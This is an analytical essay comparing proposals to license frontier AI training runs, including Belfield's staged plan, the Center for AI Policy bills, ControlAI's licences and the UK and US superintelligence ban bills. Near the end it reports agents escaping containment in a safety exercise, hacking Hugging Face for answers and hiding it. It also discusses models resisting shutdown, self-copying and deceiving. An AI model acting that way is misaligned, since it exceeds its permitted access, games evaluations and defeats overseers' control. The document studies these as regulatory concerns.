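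The author considers approval "particularly promising" for frontier AI but not ready to use. It would first need better tests, a first draft of the requirements and better tracking of compute. The scheme could also begin by requiring approval only for release, then add approval for training once models become more attractive to thieves. This suggests that the author's case for a training licence depends mostly on the risk of theft. Companies may also find the security requirements the hardest to meet. The author cites work by RAND suggesting that even large investments might not keep out the best-equipped states. A licensor that demanded protection against those states might have to refuse every application.

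### From notice to permission

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats pre-approval of training runs as something a government could move to gradually. The paper is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. It covers four institutions: national regulation, an international agency to monitor national rules, an agreement controlling the most advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

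At first, national regulation would only require the imagined company to tell the government about a planned run before starting it. As models became more capable, the government would begin to require a risk assessment beforehand, covering the capabilities and risks the company expects, its information security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors would comment on the document, or auditors would carry out the assessment themselves. It is not clear whether a bad assessment at this stage would stop the run. In time, the regulator would have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. If the company could not satisfy the regulator that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead.

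The company would also have to meet stricter security standards, and regulators could eventually decide whether it may release the finished model. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how much large data centres were being used, and might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run.

In Belfield's proposal, access to chips is the main incentive to cooperate. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to gather the thousands of advanced chips it needs, and a country without an approved system of regulation could not import them. The proposal therefore deals with companies moving abroad better than a rule about which models people may use. It depends on a few countries keeping control of the chip supply and agreeing on how to use that control.

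The same dependence explains why Belfield treats nuclear power as a more encouraging example than *Certified Safe* does. Like a nuclear programme, a frontier run needs large, expensive facilities and scarce components. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The comparison concerns how easily a government can find and block a project, not whether regulators can predict a model's behaviour as well as a reactor's.

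The imagined run might never need approval under this plan. Belfield starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations but expects it to rise, so that the rules always cover only a few of the largest runs. He thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, about 2,000 times the size of the imagined one. If the threshold rose at a similar pace, a 10^26 run could fall below it by the time pre-approval was required. Raising the threshold would be sensible if danger depended on being among the very largest models, but it would exempt smaller runs even if better methods made them dangerous.

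Belfield also expects compliance to add little work, since companies already assess risks before an expensive run and could share that assessment. This is plausible for a notice or a report, but a company that needs permission must also wait for it, and *Certified Safe* lists that kind of delay among the deep problems.

### What a safety case can show before training

The main document in Belfield's second stage would resemble a safety case, which many countries require from companies that build and operate nuclear plants. The writer of a safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which part of the argument. Engineers often draw this argument as a tree in goal structuring notation, which they have used for aircraft, submarines and railways.

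*Certified Safe* also recommends this kind of argument, but only once the model exists. The company would use it to show that the model meets requirements too abstract for any single test to check. Belfield would ask for one before the run, when most of the evidence about the model is still missing. At that stage, the company may be able to show that training the model is acceptably safe, but not that the model will be safe to sell.

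For the imagined run, the argument might have three branches. The first is that thieves will not get the weights, and the evidence could include a trial attack on the data centre by outside experts. The second is that nobody will put the model to serious use before testing it, and the company could point to its access controls. The third is that staff will notice if the model becomes more capable than planned and will stop the run. The evidence for this would be a testing schedule, the results of small experiments and the company's record of past predictions.

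An inspector could check most of the first two branches before training starts. The third depends partly on a forecast, but a good testing schedule makes the forecast matter less because the company can still find out in time if it is wrong. This is a reason to prefer a safety case to a bare prediction, since a reviewer can ask what happens if the prediction fails. However, a tidy diagram can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. One proposal would give each claim a probability and combine them into a figure for the whole case, but nobody has a sound way to choose those numbers for most large-scale harms from AI.

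### Licensing something that does not exist yet

The comparison with drug approval does not hold for the final decision to sell a drug. The FDA bases that decision on trials of an existing drug, whereas a licensor must decide whether to allow training before there is a model to test. A forecast cannot replace trials of the finished model, so the licensor could not know at this stage that the model would be safe.

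But American drug law also requires an earlier permission. Before a company tries a new compound on people, it must apply to the FDA, which takes up to 30 days to review the plan. Nobody yet knows whether the drug is safe and effective, so the agency uses studies of dosage and toxicity done before any human trial to judge whether the trial is safe enough to carry out. A training licence is much closer to this permission than to approval for sale. The same is true of the rules for experimental aircraft, rocket launches and work with dangerous pathogens, which all let officials control a hazardous activity before they know how it will turn out.

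The comparison with drug trials is still weak because researchers have already studied the compound itself before the first human trial, whereas a small test model is a different model from the large one, which may have abilities that the small one does not show at all. Avin's design comes closest to solving this problem because the company enlarges its models gradually and outsiders test each step, much as drug trials begin with a few people and low doses. It would still miss a danger that appeared suddenly between two steps.

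A licensor can therefore reasonably refuse a run because the data centre is insecure, or because the company has no plan for stopping or will not let outsiders test the model. Officials can observe all of these in advance. They would have much less evidence for refusing a well-protected run because they expected the model to be able to design a pathogen. A forecast that the model will pose little danger would be an equally poor reason to approve a careless run. This favours provisional approval of the kind Smith of RAND suggested, with the imagined company licensed at first only up to its first checkpoint.

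## The Center for AI Policy's model statutes

The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had defended the senators' framework, published an outline of a licensing statute in 2023 and complete bills in 2024 and 2025, all meant as templates for congressional offices. The 2024 bill would have required companies to get a permit before training an advanced model, and it specified who would decide on applications, how fast and on what evidence. The group's 2025 announcement described a permit for deployment instead.

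### The 2023 outline

*Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (2023), the group's launch post, proposed a federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier AI development. It also proposed strict liability for severe harms, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had not been careless. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum stated more bluntly that the group believed governments would probably have to stop unsafe AI development for several years to prevent a catastrophe. Governments would therefore need the ability to shut projects down, which a check at release would not give them.

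In a comment to a federal advisory committee, the Center for AI Policy said a company should need a licence before it could "develop or deploy" a new frontier model. The regulator would decide whether the planned safety and security measures were adequate for the risks it anticipated, both from people using the model as a weapon and from the model pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

The outline counted a model as frontier if it met any one of several tests. These included the number of parameters, the cost of training, a score of 70% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and training on more than a trillion tokens. Readers of the launch post quickly pointed out that these tests would cover many existing models. Nearly every open language model of the previous six months had used a trillion tokens or more, and dozens of tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 already scored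 above 70% on MMLU. One reader searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found 3,276 results, and concluded that the government would have to review them all.

The group had set the exam-score threshold just above 68.9%, the score of Llama 2, then the best open model. It saw little point in regulating anything weaker, since people could use Llama 2 instead. It agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but said critics were confusing the models the authority would have power over with the ones it would restrict. Because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, the legal definition had to include some harmless models to be sure of covering the dangerous ones.

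That is a fair answer to the charge that the definition was careless, but a developer whose harmless model fell within it would still have to apply and wait. One critic expected a regulator facing thousands of requests either to become so intrusive that everyone wanted it abolished, or to approve everything without review. Another worried that officials would hold back new safety methods. A supporter found it hard to imagine regulators banning a safety technique, but another commenter noted that a rule requiring approval above a certain size bans everything above that size, including safety research, until regulators approve it.

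The problem of breadth would also get worse with time. One reader supposed that 10^27 operations is a dangerous amount of training with today's methods, and that algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After ten years they would be about 1,000 times as efficient (2^10 = 1,024), so 10^24 operations would be just as dangerous. A threshold low enough to remain safe would eventually cover most people working on generative AI, and the reader thought the Center for AI Policy should admit this. The group did want thresholds to track efficiency, and suggested borrowing the concept of "effective compute", which the AI company Anthropic uses in its own safety policy.

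The group dropped the token test in response to the criticism. It also promised to exempt existing open-source models, offer a quick process for clearly harmless systems, and adopt a tiered scheme that required only reporting in the lower tiers. The next draft included most of these changes.

### Four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy posted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in March 2024 and formally launched it on April 9. The group's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) page presents the act as the legislative counterpart to one part of a 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI. In the group's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe, the lawyer who by then ran it, argued that private companies lack the incentives to fully address the risk on their own.

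Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024). It would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration under a head whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could pay many of its staff 150% of the normal base salary. The bill sorted AI systems into four levels:

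| Level of concern | Systems covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium | At first, those trained with 10^24 operations or more that do not belong in a higher level | Register the training plan, test every month |
| High | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
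| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The medium level is a form of notification. Before training, the developer would register who was doing the work and where, the maximum compute, the system's purpose and its final scores on benchmarks chosen by the agency. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for final scores before training, and the requirement only makes sense if the scores are forecasts. The developer would then test the model each month. If it reached 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report, because the model would now belong in the high level.

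Monthly testing works better for slow training runs than for fast ones. The hypothetical company in the academic designs, which has 20,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, weeks before its first test was due. Testing after a set amount of compute, as in *Certified Safe*, would avoid this problem.

A company aiming for the frontier would know from the start that it belonged in the high level. One with more modest aims could register at the medium level and start training, but might have to stop partway through to apply for a permit.

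### Which permits come before training

High-concern systems would need four kinds of permit. A hardware permit would cover a particular collection of chips, and the holder would have to reapply before substantially adding to it. A training permit would cover one system, and a weights permit would allow possession of one set of weights. A deployment permit would allow the release of one final version to a defined set of users. The arrangement resembles the one Smith of RAND imagined for Microsoft and OpenAI, with an additional permit for the weights.

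A developer would need the hardware and training permits before starting a run. It would need the permit to possess weights once the first checkpoints existed, which in practice is early in training. The bill would also have required the agency to track high-performance AI hardware, though Mowshowitz wanted it to specify which hardware counted.

Eight criteria applied specifically to a training permit. The applicant would have to supply:

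1. the maximum capabilities it intended the system to have;
2. an explanation of why a system with those capabilities would be safe;
3. a theory predicting how capabilities would develop during training;
4. a plan for results that departed from the theory, including a possible full halt and a report to the government;
5. a compute budget, a timeframe and a schedule;
6. protection against the model escaping during training;
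7. a plan for who, inside the company and in government, would receive what information and when;
8. a plan for detecting attempts at unauthorised access.

The first three items concern a model that nobody has built yet, and the fourth requires the company to say in advance what it will do if its theory is wrong.

More general factors also counted, including the applicant's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and its resources, abilities and reputation. A record of good forecasts is probably the best evidence a licensor could have that an applicant's next forecast can be trusted. A new company would have no such record, which would put it at a disadvantage however good its plan.

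Officials would have to consider all these factors, but the agency would write the rules that turned them into a scoring rubric, setting each factor's weight and the standard for passing. The agency could also require outside audits, trial attacks on the applicant's systems, limits on compute, watermarks or insurance. The bill provided many grounds for refusing an application, whereas the senators' framework had provided none.

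### One company's application

Under this bill, the imagined company would have needed permits in 2024 for its run of slightly more than 10^26 operations, because the run was more than 100 times the medium level's threshold and the company wanted a general-purpose model near the frontier.

The company first checks whether it can use the fast track, a form of under two pages. The bill's examples of suitable systems include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. A general-purpose language model differs greatly from most of these, so the company files a full application for the training permit. The company, or perhaps the firm that rents it the chips, also applies for a hardware permit, showing that the data centre's operator knows who its customers are and can keep out hackers and intruders.

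The agency randomly selects three people, called "AI Judges", to hear the application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges score the application and can approve it, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. They have 60 days, about half the length of the run. A company that applies while its chips are still on order might lose no time, but one that already has 20,000 chips could have to leave them idle for two months. The bill also allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet the deadline.

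If the judges refused a permit, the company could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Training anyway, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, or lying on the application would be a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison.

Once the company has a permit, it can start training. As training proceeds, it compares the model's abilities with its own theory. If they diverge, it carries out its plan, which can go as far as stopping completely. If it decides halfway through to add a feature missing from the application, it needs a new permit. Mowshowitz could not work out what counted as a feature. He consulted Google's AI model Gemini, and its answer was that even a button for clearing the chat history might qualify, while an improvement to the model's efficiency would not, even though the efficiency improvement matters more for safety.

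After training, the company must apply to deploy the model under a different set of criteria. It must give evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. It must also show that it can monitor the model and shut it down. The judges consider whether the model could help make biological weapons, spread by itself or speed up AI research. They may still refuse, since a training permit does not guarantee permission to deploy.

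### Objections from both sides

Mowshowitz supported the bill's general plan and called it serious and thoughtful. Much of his criticism concerned the scoring. He argued that an applicant could assemble expensive resources, try to do well on everything, and still not know what would qualify it for a permit. Judging applicants partly by reputation would also let officials favour insiders or refuse a permit to someone the government disliked, such as Elon Musk. He wanted clear rules and firm requirements for more of the items. That would work for access controls or a compute budget, but not for the theory of how capabilities develop, because nobody knows how to specify an adequate one.

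He also thought the appeals favoured the wrong party. He argued that criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst error there is convicting an innocent person, whereas the worst error in licensing is approving a dangerous model. He would have preferred easier requirements and fewer chances to meet them. This objection conflicts with his earlier one, because appeals also protect applicants from unfair treatment by officials, which is the danger he saw in judging by reputation.

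Other complaints were more specific. He considered 10^24 operations too low a start for the medium level. The agency would have to review its thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate, but had no matching duty to relax those that were no longer necessary. The fast track looked at a system's purpose when the danger depends on its abilities, and he doubted that image generators belonged on the list. Someone who used or improved a frontier model without ever asking for a permit would commit only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison, so a developer that expected a refusal would have a reason not to apply. (A later federal proposal, summarised in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), includes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.)

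Open models would have had trouble meeting the bill's criteria for deployment because a developer that publishes its weights cannot trace copies, shut them down or stop people from retraining them. An open model would fail five of the eight considerations by Mowshowitz's count, but the bill required officials to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions. He thought the bill should have stated openly that it would ban open weights at the high level.

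Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read. He objected especially to the agency's rulemaking powers. The agency could skip the usual waiting period for congressional review if delay would create a major security risk. It could also reissue a rule that Congress had struck down if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20%. Mowshowitz defended the first power because Congress could still overturn the rule later, but agreed that the second was an obvious evasion and should be removed.

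Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the whole scheme was unconstitutional. Matt Mittelsteadt criticized a clause asking courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the Act, instead of striking it out, so that it still reduced risk as much as possible. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but later changed his mind, though he was unsure whether judges could lawfully amend the Act this way.

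The emergency powers worried critics as well. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and any extension would need Congress's approval. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier AI work. Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but could think of no better way to stop a system that posed an imminent threat. The powers would also let the government stop a training run it had already approved, which a permit requirement alone cannot do.

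Jules Robins, the only other person to take up Mowshowitz's public request to read the bill, feared that it might do too little, and thought it would work only if the top officials embraced its purpose. A developer might avoid strict treatment by training a powerful model for a supposedly narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, that might require it to understand a great deal about the world. Robins also mentioned new Google research on training without a central stock of specialised chips, which would make runs harder to find. Mowshowitz expected such methods to remain inefficient for some time at the scale that matters.

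Mowshowitz also showed the bill to an acquaintance experienced in behind-the-scenes political work, who called it "a very good v1". The acquaintance objected mainly to creating a new agency, which would have to build its staff and enforcement from nothing, when an existing department could have taken on the job.

### The 2025 Act

The group released a new version, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29, 2025. In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2025) said that the Act would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems. It would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer's safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit, demand further safeguards if it considered them necessary, and issue a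 permit to deploy.

The exemption was far more generous than anything in the earlier drafts. In 2023 one reader of the launch post had suggested covering models that cost more than $10 million to train, and another had proposed covering organisations with more than $100 million to spend on computing for AI research. How many companies the new law would have covered depends on whether the $1 billion limit applied to each model or to a developer's total spending. According to the statement quoted in the California bill analysis, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each at the time, so a per-model limit might have exempted nearly all of them. The announcement refers to what a developer spends, which suggests adding up the cost of its training runs, and the largest companies could then have passed $1 billion fairly quickly. Either way, a developer could tell from its budget whether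 the law applied, without guessing what its model would be able to do.

The announcement mentions no permit for training and does not explain the change. In it, Green-Lowe focuses on release, arguing that existing law let companies deploy any model, however dangerous. One likely reason for the change is that an auditor can examine a finished model but can only read about a planned one. Politics may have mattered too. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the Act ambitious by the standards of Congress that year, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival. It offers a cost estimate and a policy brief with the bill, and invites offices to take only the parts they want.

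The 2025 Act kept some of the protection that a training permit would have given by setting minimum standards for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI data centres and requiring them to check who their customers were. These rules address theft but not dangerous use inside a company. The deployment permit would cover that use only if the law counted internal use as deployment.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the group's original belief that governments might need to prevent unsafe development for years. A company that did not want to sell its model could train it without asking permission, and the government could stop the run only with the Act's emergency powers. These now included compensation for innocent parties, which should make officials somewhat less reluctant to use them, since the company would no longer bear the whole loss if a run they shut down later proved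 harmless.

The group had little time to promote the new version. It worked with Congress until May 2025 and then stopped most of its operations for lack of money, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* page.

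## Licences combined with a ban on superintelligence

Two other plans keep the Center for AI Policy's original idea that governments might have to stop unsafe AI development. Both would ban building superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and require licences for the most capable systems that remained legal. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has promoted one plan since 2024, when it published *A Narrow Path*. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the other in Congress in September 2026.

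Under most licensing schemes, officials weigh a company's precautions against the danger of its model, and a good enough plan could win approval for almost any system. Supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so no plan for building one could be good enough. (Avin's flowchart has a similar top category, in which training a very high-risk model is a crime.) A ban gives the licensor a definite reason to refuse an application, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not. But to apply it, officials would have to predict what a model could do before it is trained.

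### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has an American and a British version. In the American version, Congress would move the US AI Safety Institute, created in November 2023, out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent regulator. A panel of commissioners would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from the regulated companies could fund it. ControlAI would accept placing the regulator in another department, such as Energy or Homeland Security, but advises against Defense and the intelligence agencies because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies. The British version would give the UK's AI Security Institute similar powers under the science ministry.

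The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 operations | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations a second | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
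| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Declare the purpose and the sector |

The plan for the training licence must cover both the model's development and its intended use. In the British version, it must also match the promises that leading AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, where they agreed to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. ControlAI asks for much less detail than the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill or *Certified Safe*. It does not require a forecast of the model's capabilities or a schedule of tests during training, and it sets no deadline for the regulator's decision. A short brief can reasonably leave these details for later, but they determine whether a training licence would work.

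The hypothetical company with 20,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations after about 12 days, so its four-month run would need a training licence. The European Union uses the same threshold, but a company that crosses it there does not have to wait for permission.

The compute licence would apply to much smaller facilities. Its threshold of 10^17 operations a second is the peak speed of about 100 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at half that speed, as the European Commission assumes in its example, those chips would take more than six years to complete a run of 10^25 operations. The low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid attention by dividing a run among many small sites. But many data centres that could never do a covered run by themselves would also need licences.

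ControlAI wants the application licence partly to close a loophole that would let a company build a dangerous general-purpose model and then ask a regulator, such as one for medical software, to approve only one narrow use of it. With an application licence, officials would know every declared use of the model and would carry out another review when someone modified it. Applications similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval if the model's capabilities had not grown significantly. Because many firms build products on other companies' models, the scheme would depend on most of them qualifying for automatic approval.

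None of ControlAI's three licences is specifically for the finished model. The proposals from the Center for AI Policy and from Smith of RAND both included a separate permission to offer a model to users. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer might need an application licence for its own chatbot, which would let officials examine it before release. A proposed AI Security Board could also order a dangerous model shut down. But ControlAI does not specify any test that a model must pass after training and before its first use.

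### Four prohibitions

ControlAI would also regulate models above certain "general intelligence benchmarks", but it doesn't specify the benchmarks or scores. The AI Security Board would choose them with advice from a group of scientists.

It is more specific about what it would forbid, and its prohibitions would also cover models too small to need a training licence:

1. An AI system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
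2. Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case for its capabilities of concern.
3. A system must not escape its designated environment. It must not use outside systems or networks either, even with its owner's permission, if the regulator considers that unsafe.
4. AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

The second rule sets a higher standard than the training licence, which only requires an applicant to present a plan. Under this rule, the applicant would also have to show that the plan is good enough. The rule is harder to apply to developers below the compute threshold because they file no application. They would have to decide for themselves whether their safety cases were robust, and the regulator might look at a case only after something had gone wrong.

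Officials could check compliance with the fourth rule fairly well before a run, because it concerns how the company works rather than what the model will be able to do. But the rule is broad, and developers already use AI models to write code, produce training data and grade other models' answers. ControlAI is concerned about runaway development, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can follow. A regulator would have to distinguish that from ordinary use of AI tools, and the brief does not show where the boundary would be.

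The first rule bans superintelligence itself. A licensor could enforce it before a training run begins only by predicting the finished model's abilities.

### A British bill with no licence

ControlAI has also drafted a bill for the British Parliament with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8, 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban superintelligence and restrict the steps towards it, but it drops the three licences, so developers would not need to apply for approval before training a model.

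The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because of its ability to neutralise, evade or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who tried to develop such a system, or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's destruction.

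Because few developers would admit to building such a thing, the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, which at first means computing power. The Home Secretary would designate major suppliers, and they would have to record who their customers were, how much computing each one got and, as far as they knew, what it was for.
- Skills, meaning a model's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technologies with little or no human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data.
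- Accelerants, which at first means automated AI research. Deliberately working towards it would carry the same penalties as developing superintelligence.

Suppose the company did its training run in Britain and the new model was clearly better at hacking than the last one. A court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to do so. It would then ask whether the company had properly considered that risk and acted as a reasonable developer would. If the company had skipped a required precaution connected with the risk, that alone could establish recklessness unless the company had evidence to the contrary.

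The company might therefore find out only after training whether it had committed a serious crime. With a licence, it would have known beforehand what the government considered acceptable. Developers themselves might accept this argument for licensing. But a careless company could cite its licence in its defence if the model later caused harm.

The government would still have ways to stop a run. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that someone was likely to break the law and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The suppliers' records would show large purchases of computing power, so the Home Secretary could suspend the activity before training began. If a model's precursor skills were approaching a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could halt work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had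 broken no rule. In both cases, unlike under a licence, the government would have to act first.

Two smaller provisions would help any licensor. Inspectors could test a model without letting the developer watch or record the tests, so the developer could not train its next model to pass them. The Home Secretary would also have to give Parliament evidence that the required precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review that evidence at least every six months.

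The bill will probably not become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, without government backing, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely pass. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

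The American bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause and a permit requirement. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, and introduced it on September 23. In the House it is H.R. 10538.

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between those dates. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says the introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The best models of 2026 already match skilled people at many kinds of mental work, so the early wording might have banned products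 already on sale. A second definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Below that line, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan says means systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Wilkins reports that the department's secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed, so the figure is probably only a starting point.

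The hypothetical company could not begin its run during the pause, and it would not know how long to keep its chips reserved. Creating a cabinet department, filling its posts and writing its first rules could easily take more than a year. The staffing condition also gives politicians a good deal of control over the pause. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

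After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to give the secretary complete access to its data centres and digital systems. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or resist shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

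People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Wilkins adds that employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. That last penalty might deter people more reliably than prison, since a prosecutor would not have to ask a jury to send an engineer to jail.

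### Would the department have to approve a training plan?

The bill requires a company to get a charter before it can work on advanced AI, and approval before it releases the finished system. It is less clear what happens when a chartered company is ready to start a particular training run.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department would have to make rules under which companies "submit pre-development plans" and "get final approval before public deployment". If companies only have to submit a plan, this part of the scheme is a form of notification. The word "final" might imply an earlier approval, but it could just as well mean the last step before release. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes federal approval of a system before deployment and does not mention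 approval of the plan.

According to these accounts, the bill would license developers and require notice of each training run and a review of each model before release. Wilkins's description of a permit scheme fits the charter, because a company without one could not legally train an advanced model. A chartered company could probably start further runs without new permission. This is close to the most natural reading of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, except that the bill adds an explicit prohibition.

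The department could turn the notice into a licence for each run by writing rules that made companies wait for an answer before starting. It could also make following an approved plan a condition of the charter. How strict the system was would therefore depend largely on who ran the department.

### Proving that a model will stay below the line

A licensor enforcing a ban has to judge how likely a run is to produce superintelligence by accident. Suppose capability had a single scale, with superintelligence starting at 100, and a company forecast that its next model would score 80. If errors in such forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of reaching 100 would be about 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be about 16%.

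A chance of 2.3% may sound tolerable, but the ban is meant to be permanent and the department would license many runs. If it approved fifty, each with an independent 2.3% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one would cross is

1 − 0.977^50 ≈ 0.69.

To keep the total risk under 1%, the department could accept a chance of only about 0.02% for each run. If forecast errors had a standard deviation of 10, it would have to refuse any model with a forecast above about 65. A ban that started at 100 would therefore stop many models that would never have come near 100. Better forecasts would narrow the gap between 65 and 100, and large unexpected jumps in ability would widen it.

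No scale exists for measuring superintelligence. Applying the first American definition would require a list of human tasks and a rule for deciding when a system is better at most of them. The second depends on whether a system could disempower humanity, which nobody can safely test directly. The British definition has the same difficulty, because a court would have to decide whether a system could subvert the police before the system did so.

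Both plans therefore target simpler abilities that might come before superintelligence. ControlAI's plan would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems, and its British draft lists four precursor skills. Casar said the American bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign to monitor, so the bill may not ban every precursor outright.

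These abilities are easier to test for, but some may be too common to separate legal systems from illegal ones. Any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie, so if the capacity to deceive were enough to make a system illegal, the department would have to refuse nearly every capable language model. It would probably set a level for each ability instead, and would then have to forecast whether a system would exceed it, though the quantities would be smaller and easier to measure.

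The sponsors' early definition also included systems that could easily be modified to become superintelligent. This would make the task even harder, because a company would have to predict both what its model could do and what other people could add to it later. The company has some control over those additions if it keeps the model's weights private, but loses it if it publishes them.

Testing during training would make the department less dependent on forecasts, but it would also give companies a reason not to test thoroughly, because a company that finds a forbidden ability may lose the model and face prosecution. The British draft tries to deal with this by reducing or removing liability for people who took the required precautions and reported an accident. A licensing law with prison terms as long as those in the American bill would need a similar provision.

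### Reasons for a ban, and objections

Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. In a PoliticsHome article, he argued that a system built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He argued that by the time a model could do all this to a dangerous degree, it would be too late to regulate it, though he did not claim that current models could.

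Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or disastrously, and objected to "playing such games". Another, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, spoke only for himself and thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. These endorsements are too few to show how common such worries are inside the companies.

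The sponsors could also point to a recent incident. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The incident is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, which a check at release would not prevent. It is weaker evidence for licensing the training run, because a rule about how companies contain models during tests would have addressed the problem more directly.

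Casar objected to companies making voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, and said no other industry works that way. Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where its technology may go next. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but also limits what the new department could learn from a plan.

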